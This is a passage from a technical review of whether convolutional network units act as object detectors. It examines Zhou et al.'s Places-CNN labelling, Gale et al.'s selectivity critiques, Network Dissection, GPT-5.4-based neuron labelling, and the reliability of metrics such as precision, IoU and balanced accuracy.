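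*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a test that doesn't require participants to name anything. A participant learns what activates a unit and then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing is right half the time, and an invented theme helps only if it predicts the unit's responses. The result depends on which images the researchers pick. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel took the reference images from those that activated a unit most strongly and the new ones from those ranked just below, and collected three responses to every trial. Zhou's team didn't run such a test on their units, but it wouldn't have replaced the naming task, because a participant can choose correctly without being able to name what the unit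 responds to.

### What the 2014 paper leaves out

Zhou and colleagues don't state how many workers labelled each unit, how often workers agreed, or how the team chose between different names. These details matter because three workers independently writing "lamp" is better evidence that the theme is obvious than one worker writing it.

Precision was apparently not calculated by simply dividing a count of images by 60. Gale and colleagues give the precision of one of Zhou's lamp units as 0.84, but 50 images out of 60 gives 0.83 and 51 gives 0.85. The figure may be an average over several workers, or the planted images may have taken up three of the 60 places, in which case 48 out of 57 gives 0.84.

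Zhou, Bau and colleagues report that three raters independently wrote a short phrase for each unit and gave a confidence score. The team used the most common phrase if the raters agreed and the most confident rater's phrase if they didn't. The researchers don't say how often the raters disagreed, and in those cases the most confident rater may have been wrong. The 2014 paper doesn't mention a confidence score, so the two accounts may describe different rounds of labelling.

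### People saw far fewer objects in synthesised images

Gale and colleagues asked people a similar question about an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and got a much lower figure. Instead of photographs, they used images made by activation maximisation, in which a search procedure adjusts the numbers fed to an image generator until the generated image activates the unit strongly while staying realistic. They made 100 images for each unit and showed them together in a 10 × 10 panel.

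Five or six paid volunteers looked at each panel. They said whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, named it in simple terms ("fish" rather than "goldfish"). In training, they had learned to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units for which at least 80% of viewers answered "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
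| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% |

The 4.3% at conv5 corresponds to 11 of the 256 units. To be counted, a unit needed "yes" answers from at least four of five viewers, or five of six. Viewers largely agreed about what those units showed (89.5% overlap between their answers), but the object they named matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph only 34.1% of the time.

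The output layer provides a check on the method. Each output unit is trained to stand for one ImageNet category, yet only 59.3% of these units passed the test. A method that misses so many units with known meanings will also miss some object units in conv5. This suggests that 4.3% is too low an estimate of the share of conv5 units with a recognisable object theme. The 59.3% can't be used to correct that estimate, because output units aren't perfect detectors and some categories are hard to draw.

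There are several other reasons why 4.3% and 60% are so far apart. Zhou's figure includes units for colours and textures, which Gale's instructions excluded. Zhou's 75% is a share of images, judged by the person who chose the name, while Gale's 80% is a share of people. Gale's volunteers could also easily answer that they saw nothing, and their training made "no" a normal answer. Finally, Gale's network learned from object labels, as did ImageNet-CNN, which had fewer object units in Zhou's study than the network trained on scenes.

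The kind of picture people are shown probably matters too. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that people learn less about a unit from synthesised images than from photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested both crowd workers and experts in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) and found no evidence that a widely used type of synthesised image helped them more than simple alternatives did. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) offers a possible explanation. In the last layer of the network Inception-V1, synthesised images activate a unit by a very different route through the earlier layers than photographs do. A synthesised image may therefore reveal little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

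We can't assume the pictures explain the whole gap, because neither team showed people the same units both ways. Showing Zhou's cropped photographs with Gale's yes-or-no question would reveal how much of the 60% depends on asking people to find a theme. Gale and colleagues also measured how selectively units respond to photographs, so their evidence against object detectors doesn't depend only on synthesised images.

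### A language model in place of the workers

Researchers now often give this job to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge neurons in networks much newer than AlexNet, including OpenCLIP, which learns by matching images to text. For each neuron, GPT-5.4 received the 20 images with the highest average activation, each with a heatmap of where the neuron responded. It had to say whether a single visual feature explained all 20 images and give a short description.

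Dravid's team compared neurons that have a close counterpart in an independently trained network with neurons that don't. In larger OpenCLIP models, GPT-5.4 found a single feature in a larger share of the neurons with counterparts and a smaller share of the others.

This improves on the 2014 task in several ways. The team published the full prompt, and the model could answer that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. They also varied the number of images from 2 to 50. The share of neurons judged to have a single feature fell as the model saw more images and began to level off at around 20, so judgments based on only a few images overstate how many neurons have a single feature.

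Most importantly, the team tested whether the judgments predict how a neuron responds to new images. After GPT-5.4 had been shown a neuron's top 20 images, it received 10 new ones without heatmaps. Five were the neuron's next-strongest images, and five came at random from the weaker half of its range. GPT-5.4 sorted them with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It found only 70% of the next-strongest images, although these ranked 21st to 25th out of 50,000, so what it had learned from the top 20 often failed to carry over to images just below them. The comparison images were also easy to tell apart from the strong ones. A unit that responds to lamps and, slightly less, to candles would seem to respond only to lamps if the other images were all beaches and forests.

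Like the human task, this one judges a neuron only by its top images, so the objection Agrawal's group raised in 2014 still applies. Oikarinen and colleagues add that this ignores weaker activations. They compared several automatic methods of describing units by how well the descriptions predicted activations across a whole image set. Two methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen's group thinks one likely reason is that those two methods focus on the images that activate a unit most and produce descriptions that are too specific.

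Judging all the images is hard for people because most objects are rare. Suppose lamps appear in 100 of 10,000 images and workers make mistakes 13% of the time. They correctly mark 87 of the lamp images and wrongly mark 1,287 of the others, so 94% of their marks are wrong. Oikarinen's team estimated that having three raters check a single description against the full image set would cost about $600, and they cut this to $0.72 by choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings statistically. A model can process many more images cheaply, so researchers could reconsider using only the top 20.

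The prompt also nudges the model towards finding a theme by telling it that a neuron may have a single feature even if the objects differ, and that the shared pattern "may not be easily nameable". This advice is reasonable because some real units respond to patterns with no name, but it also makes a "yes" answer easier to justify.

Using one model for every neuron removes the differences between workers, but any bias in the model affects every verdict. Dravid's error bars come from repeating the test on different sets of 100 neurons, so they show how much the neurons vary, but not how biased the model is or whether GPT-5.4 would give the same neuron the same verdict twice.

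Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that the number of features a neuron responds to depends on how broadly a feature is defined. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one feature if "mammals" counts and two if only species do, just as a unit can pass as a detector of "light" but fail as a detector of "lamp". They therefore claim only relative trends between groups of neurons that the same model evaluated in the same way. Those trends are enough to address their question about scale, but not to establish whether a particular unit in Places-CNN detects lamps.

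## Counting object units and explaining which objects appear

Once every pool5 unit in Places-CNN had been labeled, Zhou and colleagues counted the object units and asked why the network had units for some objects but not others. They tested two explanations using photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects.

### The units in pool5

By Zhou and colleagues' count, 141 of the 256 pool5 units in Places-CNN (55%) detect objects. Fifteen units respond to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Units for the same object respond to different versions of it. Each lamp unit responds to a particular type of lamp, and the people units differ in the size of the people they respond to and in what those people are doing. This is probably because a person who fills the photograph and a distant figure in a street look too different for one filter to match both.

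In ImageNet-CNN, 15 units respond to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs. ImageNet has many animal categories, and Zhou and colleagues note that the units tend to follow them. Their paper doesn't give a total for this network, but their slides do, and Hays reproduces the slides in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a lecture at Georgia Tech.

| | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN |
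| --- | --- | --- |
| Object units, from the paper | 141 | not given |
| Object units, from the slides | 151 | 59 |
| Object classes in the paper's chart | 52 | 28 |
| Classes with the most units | buildings, trees, grass, floors | dogs, birds, people, wheels |

By either count, Places-CNN has about two and a half times as many object units as ImageNet-CNN. The gap may be larger for whole objects, because ImageNet-CNN's 28 classes include parts such as wheels, heads, legs and faces.

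The total for Places-CNN is less certain than the gap. Besides the counts of 141 and 151, the 2017 recount of human-written names gave 114, and *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (2016) counts 117 in a scene-trained network under another rule. Zhou's team also don't say whether a unit had to pass their 75% precision rule to be counted. About 154 pool5 units would have passed it. If all 141 object units were among them, only 13 would be left for colours, textures, parts and whole scenes, whereas the 2017 recount put 80 of its 194 named units in those groups. So the 141 probably includes units that fail the rule. One example in the slides is a "pool table" unit of type "object" with a precision of 70%.

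Some of the 52 classes are weaker discoveries than others. Grass, sky, sand and water are surfaces or regions rather than objects in the everyday sense. Lighthouses, phone booths, water towers and windmills are less surprising than beds or lamps because they are also scene categories.

### Frequency or usefulness

Places-CNN might have units for the objects that appear most often in photographs, or for those that best distinguish one kind of scene from another. To compare these explanations, Zhou and colleagues used images in which nearly every object was labelled. The images came from SUN, the older scene collection that had supplied the category names for Places.

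Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014), in *SUN Database*, describe how annotators drew an outline around each object and typed its name. An annotated image has 16.8 objects of 9.5 different kinds on average. Zhou's team used 8,220 fully annotated images from the same 205 scene categories that Places-CNN had learned. None of the images were in Places, so the network hadn't trained on them. The test had four steps:

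1. The researchers matched the names that workers had given to units with SUN's object names by hand, and counted the units for each object.
2. They counted how often each object appears in the SUN images.
3. They measured how well each object, on its own, identifies each scene category. For every category they picked the most informative object, then counted how many categories each object had won.
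4. They correlated the number of units for each object with its frequency and with the number of categories it had won.

The correlation was 0.54 with frequency and 0.84 with informativeness. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the network largely identifies the objects that best distinguish between scenes.

Walls are the most common object in SUN, but in the chart of unit counts they have no more units than arcades or lighthouses. Xiao and colleagues found walls in 330 scene categories, so seeing one reveals little about the scene. Bathtubs are much rarer, but every SUN image that contains one is a bathroom.

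### A worked example

Take ten photographs each of bedrooms, bathrooms and offices, and count how many contain each of four objects. Score an object for a category by labelling a photograph with that category whenever the object is present, then averaging the accuracy on photographs that belong to the category and on photographs that don't:

$$
\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{category photos with the object}}{\text{category photos}} + \frac{\text{other photos without the object}}{\text{other photos}}\right)
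$$

| Object | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Offices | Total | Best score | Categories won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| Chair | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 87.5% (office) | 1 |
| Bed | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 95% (bedroom) | 1 |
| Bathtub | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 90% (bathroom) | 1 |

For beds and bedrooms, the score is ½(9/10 + 20/20) = 95%. Walls are the most frequent object but the least useful, because the wall rule is right about every bedroom and wrong about every other photograph. It therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

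Suppose a network has two units each for chairs, beds and bathtubs and none for walls. The number of units has a correlation of −0.95 with frequency and 1 with the number of categories won. A network that simply learned common objects would have the most units for walls. Zhou and colleagues don't give the formula for their score, so the score used here is only an illustration.

The two explanations are much harder to tell apart with real objects, because an object has to be fairly common in a scene category to identify that category. *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization* reports that people who judge a scene from a single object rely on both how often the object occurs in that category and how rarely it occurs elsewhere. A stove is good evidence of a kitchen on both counts, whereas a rice cooker is specific to kitchens but missing from most of them.

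This overlap makes the 0.54 hard to interpret. A correlation of about 0.64 between frequency and informativeness (0.54 divided by 0.84) would be enough to produce it, even if frequency had no separate connection with the number of units. Zhou's team don't report the correlation between the two measures.

### How much the 0.84 can support

The paper's charts cover only the 50 most common objects in SUN. If the correlations cover the same 50, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.71 for frequency and 0.73 to 0.91 for informativeness. These intervals favour informativeness, but the formula assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and object counts are very lopsided. They follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common object appears a tenth as often as the most common one. A few very common objects can therefore largely determine an ordinary correlation.

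Only 21 of the 50 objects are among the 52 classes that have units. Common objects such as doors, curtains, tables and cushions have no unit in the chart. The other 31 classes with units, including bridges, bookcases and swimming pools, are outside the top 50, so a correlation over the 50 would leave them out. The chart may also be incomplete, since the paper shows example units for billiard tables, paintings and staircases, but the chart includes none of the three.

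Matching names by hand adds another uncertainty. SUN has separate classes for ceiling lamps and desk lamps, so a researcher has to divide the six lamp units between them, and that choice affects both correlations. Such decisions can also change the number of different names considerably. In *Statistics of high-level scene context*, Greene (2013) corrected the object names in 3,499 annotated scenes by hand, which reduced 1,767 different names to 617. About 40% of the changes replaced overly specific descriptions with everyday names.

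Scoring objects one at a time misses those that are useful only in combination. Greene found that a classifier needed only the 64 most informative objects to reach its best performance on 16 scene categories. If only the best object for each category counted, at most 16 objects would score above zero, and at least 48 of those 64 would count as useless. But a network could still use them to classify scenes. Lamps, for instance, might never be the best evidence for any category but could help to separate bedrooms from hospital rooms.

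Object size may also affect which objects have detector units. Xiao and colleagues found that an electrical outlet covers about 0.1% of an image on average, which is a patch about 7 pixels wide in the network's 227-pixel input. Outlets are among SUN's 50 most common objects, and Places-CNN could lack a unit for them because they are too small for it to recognise. Neither correlation accounts for object size.

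### Does the result survive retraining?

Zhou's team counted the object units in one trained Places-CNN, and different initial weights could have produced different units. Bau and colleagues later trained the same design three more times from different random weights. All three networks reached almost the same accuracy and, by an automatic measure, had similar numbers of matched units and distinct concepts. The size of the count is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one training run. Bau's team don't report whether the same objects appeared each time or whether the 0.84 correlation recurred.

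The researchers also changed the training method while keeping the photographs and labels the same. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had fewer object units and more texture units. With batch normalisation, which rescales the responses of each layer, the number of matched units fell considerably, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. How useful an object is for classifying scenes may explain which object units appear, but the scene labels alone don't determine how many there are.

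A correlation also can't establish that the network developed a unit for an object because the object was useful. A direct test would keep the photographs, change the labels so that beds no longer helped predict them, and check whether the bed units disappeared. Zhou, Bau and colleagues ran a partial test, in which they continued training an ImageNet-trained network on Places and a Places-trained network on ImageNet.

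When the training task changed from ImageNet to Places, a unit for white dogs became a waterfall unit, and two other dog units became units for horses and cows, animals that appear in scene categories such as pastures and corrals. When the task changed from Places to ImageNet, several units became dog units. These results are better evidence than the correlation for the claim that the training task shapes the units, because the researchers changed the task and the units changed as a result. But they changed the photographs along with the labels, so the new units might reflect the objects in the new pictures rather than the need to tell the new categories apart.

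The features learned on ImageNet also affected which objects appeared. In the network trained on ImageNet and then on Places, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape and 31 to one with a similar texture, while only 8 switched to one with no clear similarity. A dog unit probably became a cow unit partly because cows were useful for classifying scenes and partly because it already responded to a similar-looking animal.

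### The count in a deeper network

In 2020, Bau and colleagues did a similar count for VGG-16, a deeper network trained on 365 scene categories. They found that the 512 units in its last convolutional layer match 51 object classes, 22 kinds of object part, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier match 28 object classes and 25 kinds of part.

The count of 51 object classes and the count of 52 in the 2014 chart measure different things. Zhou's workers named the units by eye. Bau's program compared the regions where each unit responds strongly with the regions that a separate segmentation network had labelled as one of 1,825 concepts. For each concept, it calculated the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the two regions divided by their combined area. It then gave each unit the concept with the highest IoU, and the count excludes units whose highest IoU was below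 4%.

This changes what counts as an object unit, because the program treats the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects as parts. A unit that responds to the upper half of a bed would count as a part unit, although a worker shown the same images could reasonably have written "bed". The two networks also differ in depth, number of units and scene categories. Width alone can change the result. When Bau's group widened conv5 in an AlexNet-type network from 256 to 768 units, many more distinct concepts appeared, but widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, made little difference.

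Gale and colleagues measured the precision of the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks, including a VGG-16 trained on 365 scene categories. None reached the 75% that Zhou's team had required in 2014. The best bus units under the automatic rule would therefore have failed the human rule, so we can't tell from the 51 classes whether VGG-16 has more or fewer object units than Places-CNN.

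### The 115 units that don't detect objects

Zhou and colleagues give two possible reasons for the remaining 115 pool5 units in Places-CNN. The network may not have finished learning, or it may also represent scenes through textures or parts. They therefore can't rule out that the network uses other representations alongside objects.

The 2017 recount gives some support to the idea that units can represent things other than objects, since 80 units had an accepted name for something else. Another 62 had no accepted name, and these may be unfinished or may respond to patterns that people find hard to describe.

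There is also a good reason for a scene network to learn more than objects. When Xiao and colleagues searched SUN for pairs of images with the most similar objects, the search matched an indoor stage with the outside of a mosque, because both were full of people, and an indoor market with an archive, because both were full of boxes. They concluded that a list of objects probably isn't enough to tell a hospital from a storefront, which also requires the scene's layout and appearance.

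## Checking a named unit against annotated images

The names and counts so far are based on each unit's top images, and Agrawal's group objected that these don't show how the unit responds to all other images. Testing a name such as "bed" requires images in which the objects are already marked, and a score that compares those marks with the unit's responses. The same unit can count as a detector under one score but not under another, which explains much of the later dispute about object detectors.

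### Outlining objects with pool5 units

Zhou and colleagues used the named pool5 units of Places-CNN to mark out regions of each annotated SUN photograph, then compared those regions with the annotators' outlines.

They report two scores, the Jaccard index (another name for IoU) and average precision (AP). To compute AP, one sorts the items by how strongly they activate the unit, notes at each correct item what share of the list so far is correct, and averages those shares. If a collection has three photographs of beds and they come 1st, 2nd and 5th, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.6, and the AP is 0.87.

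| Object | Jaccard index | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bed | 24.6% | 81.1% |
| Building | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Mountain | 11.3% | 47.6% |
| Sofa | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Fireplace | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Wardrobe | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Billiard table | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Washing machine | 3.2% | 34.4% |

Zhou and colleagues call the performance of many units "very high" and take it as strong evidence that the units detect these objects. That is fair for beds, but the overlap is small for most of the others. Some of the shortfall comes from pool5's coarse grid, which can give a unit a low score even when it finds the right object in the right place. A single active position in pool5 marks a square about 72 pixels wide. If that square fully covers a lamp 30 pixels wide and 60 high, the Jaccard index is only 35%. The index is also 35% if the square lies entirely inside a bed 150 pixels wide and 100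 high.

The two columns also seem to measure different things. If both scores described the same pixels, and 3.2% were the best overlap that any threshold could give for billiard tables, the AP couldn't exceed about 7%, yet it is 42.6%. Either the AP ranks whole photographs, or the team used a threshold far from the best one. They don't state the threshold or what they ranked. My guess is that the unit is fairly good at picking out photographs with a billiard table, which AP measures, but bad at outlining the table, which the Jaccard index measures.

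AP also depends on how common the object is. A random ranking has an AP roughly equal to the share of items that are correct. Washing machines appear in few photographs, so an AP of 34.4% for them could be a better result than 47.2% for buildings.

### Scenes and objects in one forward pass

Zhou and colleagues claim that a network can both recognise a scene and locate its objects in one forward pass (a single run of an image through the network). To classify a scene as a bedroom, the network already computes the activation maps of all 256 pool5 units. To locate the bed, the researchers take a bed unit's map, find the active region as they did for the naming task, and draw a box around it. Other systems of the time ran a network repeatedly at different locations or needed object labels during training.

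The claim is accurate as a description of the computation. But a person chose the word "bed" after looking at the unit's top images, so the complete system does use some information about objects, namely one name per unit instead of an outline in every photograph. The study also doesn't compare the boxes with ImageNet-CNN's or with those of any other localisation method. It shows that pool5 contains the location information, but not how useful that information would be as a replacement for a purpose-built detector.

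### Measures of detection

Take 10,000 photographs, of which 200 contain a lamp, and choose a threshold above which a unit counts as firing. Every photograph falls into one of four groups:

| | Lamp | No lamp | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit fires | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Unit doesn't fire | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The usual measures combine these four counts in different ways:

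| Measure | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 160 / 200 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 9,310 / 9,800 | 0.95 |
| False positive rate | 490 / 9,800 | 0.05 |
| Informedness | 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 | 0.875 |
| Precision at this threshold | 160 / 650 | 0.25 |
| IoU | 160 / (160 + 490 + 40) | 0.23 |

Informedness is recall minus the false positive rate, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so informedness and balanced accuracy always rank units in the same order. IoU leaves out the 9,310 photographs where the unit correctly stays below the threshold. When researchers apply IoU to outlines, they count pixels instead of photographs.

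The unit in this example fires on 80% of the lamps and only 5% of everything else, but three-quarters of the photographs that make it fire have no lamp. As with crowd workers who judge every image for a rare object, the errors outnumber the hits. In a collection where half the photographs contained a lamp, the same unit at the same threshold would fire on 4,000 lamps and 250 other photographs, and its precision would be 94%. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the share of photographs that contain the object (the base rate), then

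$$
\text{share of firing images without the object} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + r\pi}
$$

Recall, specificity and informedness stay the same when $\pi$ changes. Precision and IoU don't.

### A butterfly unit with a precision of 0.98

Gale and colleagues objected that a unit can pass the 2014 study's 75% precision rule while missing most instances of its object. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They used several measures to score 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.

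Their main example is unit 1199 in fc6. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. By the 2014 rule it is a monarch butterfly detector. But the collection has 1,241 monarch photographs, so the top 60 contain fewer than 5% of them. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range of activations, and 72 of them don't activate it at all.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that gives each unit its highest informedness. For unit 1199 the highest value is 0.82, which seems good, but they report that over 99% of the images above this threshold are false alarms. They call this share the false alarm rate, which is confusing because their methods section defines that term as the share of all non-members that exceed the threshold (the false positive rate). At the top-60 threshold, for instance, they give a false alarm rate of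 0.02, which matches one wrong image out of 60. One out of the 720,295 non-monarch photographs would be about 0.000001.

The figure of over 99% doesn't quite follow from their own counts. An informedness of 0.82 means that the false positive rate equals the recall minus 0.82. Only 1,169 of the 1,241 butterflies activate the unit at all, so for any threshold above zero the recall is at most 94.2% and the false positive rate at most 12.2%:

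| Threshold for unit 1199 | Butterflies above it | Other images above it | Share that aren't butterflies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Highest informedness (most false alarms the counts allow) | 1,169 | about 87,900 | 98.7% |

To reach 99%, the unit would need a recall of 98.9%, but it was inactive on 72 butterflies, too many for that recall. The unit with the highest informedness in the network, another monarch unit that scores 0.91, has the same problem. Its reported share is also over 99%, but with these counts it can't exceed about 98.1%, even if the unit responds to every butterfly. The team may have rounded up or used slightly different counts. The error is small and doesn't change the conclusion about either unit.

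False alarms are common partly because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the collection. Even a unit that finds all of them produces more false alarms than hits unless its false positive rate is below 0.17%. In a collection with equal numbers of monarchs and other images, about 11% of the images above the threshold in the table's last row would be false alarms, instead of 98.7%. Informedness gives the monarchs as a group the same weight as the other 720,295 images, so maximising it tends to favour a low threshold that lets in many other images. Precision at that threshold is therefore a rather harsh test of the unit. A threshold between the table's two rows might work much better, but Gale and colleagues don't report the best compromise.

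Their low figure for recall doesn't have this problem. For each unit, they measured the share of a class's images that activate it more strongly than any image from another class. The highest result in the network was 8%, for an fc7 unit with a precision of 0.97. So at least one photograph of something else activates that unit more strongly than 92% of the monarchs do. A single mislabelled photograph could cause this, but a version of the measure that allows 5% false alarms gave a similar pattern.

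### How far the measures disagree

The comparison also covers class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), a measure from other researchers. A unit's CCMAS is its average activation for one class minus its average for all other images, divided by the sum of the two averages. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units have a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 have a precision above 0.9. One fc7 unit has a CCMAS of 0.94, although only 11 of the 100 images that activate it most strongly belong to a single class.

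This happens because most images don't activate these units at all, which keeps the average activation for other classes close to zero. Even a unit that responds to only one photograph has a perfect CCMAS for that photograph's class. Another fc7 unit scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans are the most common class among its top images.

Across all the units, precision has a correlation of only 0.15 with maximum informedness and 0.38 with CCMAS. A paper that reports only one of these measures therefore gives readers little idea of how the units would score on the others.

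The Gale team's standard for high selectivity comes from earlier work by some of its members on small recurrent networks that process sequences such as lists of words. Some units in those networks responded more strongly to every word containing a particular letter than to any word without it. The team found no unit this selective in AlexNet.

### Bus units in three networks

One possible reply is that AlexNet is old and that ImageNet is the wrong training set, since the 2014 claim was about scenes. Gale and colleagues therefore tested units that Network Dissection, the MIT group's automatic matching program, had labelled as bus detectors. The units came from VGG-16 and from GoogLeNet, another deep network of the period. The test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses. These are the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in each network:

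| Network | Training images | IoU | Buses among its top 100 images | Average activation, buses and others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet objects | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 and 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet | Places scenes | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 and 11.8 |
| VGG-16 | Places scenes | 0.15 | 45 | 131.9 and 16.1 |

Judged by their top 100 images, both scene-trained units detect buses better than the object-trained one, as we would expect from the 2014 study. But the object-trained GoogLeNet has another unit that does better than the one with the highest IoU. Its IoU is only 0.08, yet 58 of its top 100 images contain buses, and none of the 49 bus units in the three networks has more.

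Forty-five out of 100 is well below the 75% rule but far above chance. Buses appear in only 0.3% of the photographs, so 100 chosen at random would contain none or perhaps one. The VGG-16 unit strongly favours buses, but it also fires at some level on 64% of the photographs without one.

The test has limits, most of which probably lower the units' scores. ImageNet labels each photograph only with its main object, so if a bus is parked behind a taxi and the label is "taxi", a bus unit's correct response counts as a false alarm. Streetcars have a separate category, so a unit that responds to large passenger vehicles in general is penalised for responding to them. This could explain how a unit can have an IoU of 0.11 on annotated scenes and no buses in its top 100 images.

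Gale and colleagues used an even cruder approximation for AlexNet. They took the largest share of a unit's top images that belongs to any one output class, instead of asking people what the top 60 images have in common. The best conv5 unit reached 0.77 on its top 100 images, just over the cut-off. A unit that responds to all dogs, with its top 60 images spread evenly over 12 breeds, would have a precision of 5/60, or 0.08, so a test based on single breeds could miss all 15 of ImageNet-CNN's dog units.

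The AlexNet test favored the units by leaving out every photograph the network had misclassified. The sample of objects, which includes monarch butterflies and buses, is too narrow to show what hidden units detect in general. Unit 1199 also belongs to a fully connected layer of an object-trained network, whereas the 2014 claim was about pool5 in a scene-trained one. The results are good evidence that high precision in the top images doesn't guarantee detection, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that convolutional networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

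### The airplane unit

Bau and colleagues tested one of their units in almost the same way and reached the opposite conclusion. Unit 150, in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16, matches airplanes. Five of the network's 365 scene categories relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but none is "airplane", and photographs in those categories don't always contain an airplane.

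The researchers checked the unit's name on ImageNet, whose images and categories don't overlap with the network's training set. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, airliners and warplanes, are aircraft. A peak activation above 23.4 in this unit separates images in these two categories from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, or an informedness of 0.71.

By this measure the butterfly unit is better:

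| | Butterfly unit | Airplane unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested by | Gale and colleagues | Bau and colleagues |
| Balanced accuracy | 91% | 85.6% |
| Informedness | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Images above the threshold that show something else | at most 98.7% | about 99%, if both kinds of error are equally common |
| Described as an object detector | no | yes |

The airplane figure in the fourth row follows from the low base rate of aircraft images. With a recall and specificity of 85.6% each, the unit would fire on 14.4% of the images in the other 998 categories, and these would far outnumber the correct detections from the two aircraft categories.

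Still, the airplane unit passed a harder test than the butterfly unit. Its network had no airplane label and had not trained on any of the test photographs, while the butterfly unit's network had "monarch butterfly" as one of its labels and was tested on its own training images. But most ImageNet categories look nothing like an aircraft, so high specificity may be easy to achieve. A unit that responded to bright sky with a dark shape in it might do nearly as well. Bau and colleagues don't report how the unit responds to birds, kites or ships, and they give this check for only one of the 512 units in that layer of the classifier.

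They also compared the unit's active region with airplane outlines in scene photographs, and the IoU was 9.0%. This is lower than the 24.6% for beds in 2014, but the highest possible IoU depends on the method. The group's 1% threshold makes each unit highlight 1% of all pixels. The five aviation categories account for 1.4% of the photographs. If airplanes filled a tenth of each of those photographs and appeared nowhere else, they would cover 0.14% of all pixels, and a unit that highlighted every airplane pixel would have an IoU of 14%. In that case, 9.0% would mean that the unit covered about two-thirds of the airplane area. The real share could be larger or smaller than a tenth.

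The segmentation network that supplied the outlines reaches an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects, so some of the disagreement between the unit and the outlines will come from errors in the outlines.

### Which scores can be trusted

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested the scores used to measure how well a name fits a unit. For example, given six images showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, a unit that fires only on pets would fire on the first three. Different names for the unit could then be scored against those responses.

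| Name | Share of firing images that fit (precision) | Share of fitting images that fire the unit (recall) | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that detects pets, precision can't distinguish the correct name, "pet", from "animal", which is too general, and recall can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too specific. Of the three measures, only IoU is highest for "pet" alone.

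Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests for any score of how well a name fits a unit. In the missing labels test, they take a name that fits a unit and delete half of the name's labels at random, as if the name were too specific. In the extra labels test, they double the number of labels by adding new ones to random images, as if the name were too general. The score should fall in both tests. They count how often it falls by more than 0.001, both for real units in image and language models and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly. To pass, a score has to fall by that much in more than 90% of cases in every test.

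The paper treats the unit's response as the truth and the name as the prediction, so the meanings of "precision" and "recall" are swapped in it. In the usual terms, the results for the scores in this dispute are:

| Score | Missing labels: real units | Missing labels: simulated units | Extra labels: real units | Extra labels: simulated units | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% | fails |
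| Recall | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 60% | 99.5% | 100% | fails |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 100% | 95.6% | 89.5% | borderline |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | passes |

Precision, which Zhou and colleagues used to select units, never falls when a name becomes too general, so it cannot detect the "lamp" or "light" problem from the naming task. Balanced accuracy, which Bau and colleagues report for the airplane unit, also fails to detect it, as does informedness, a rescaled version of the same measure.

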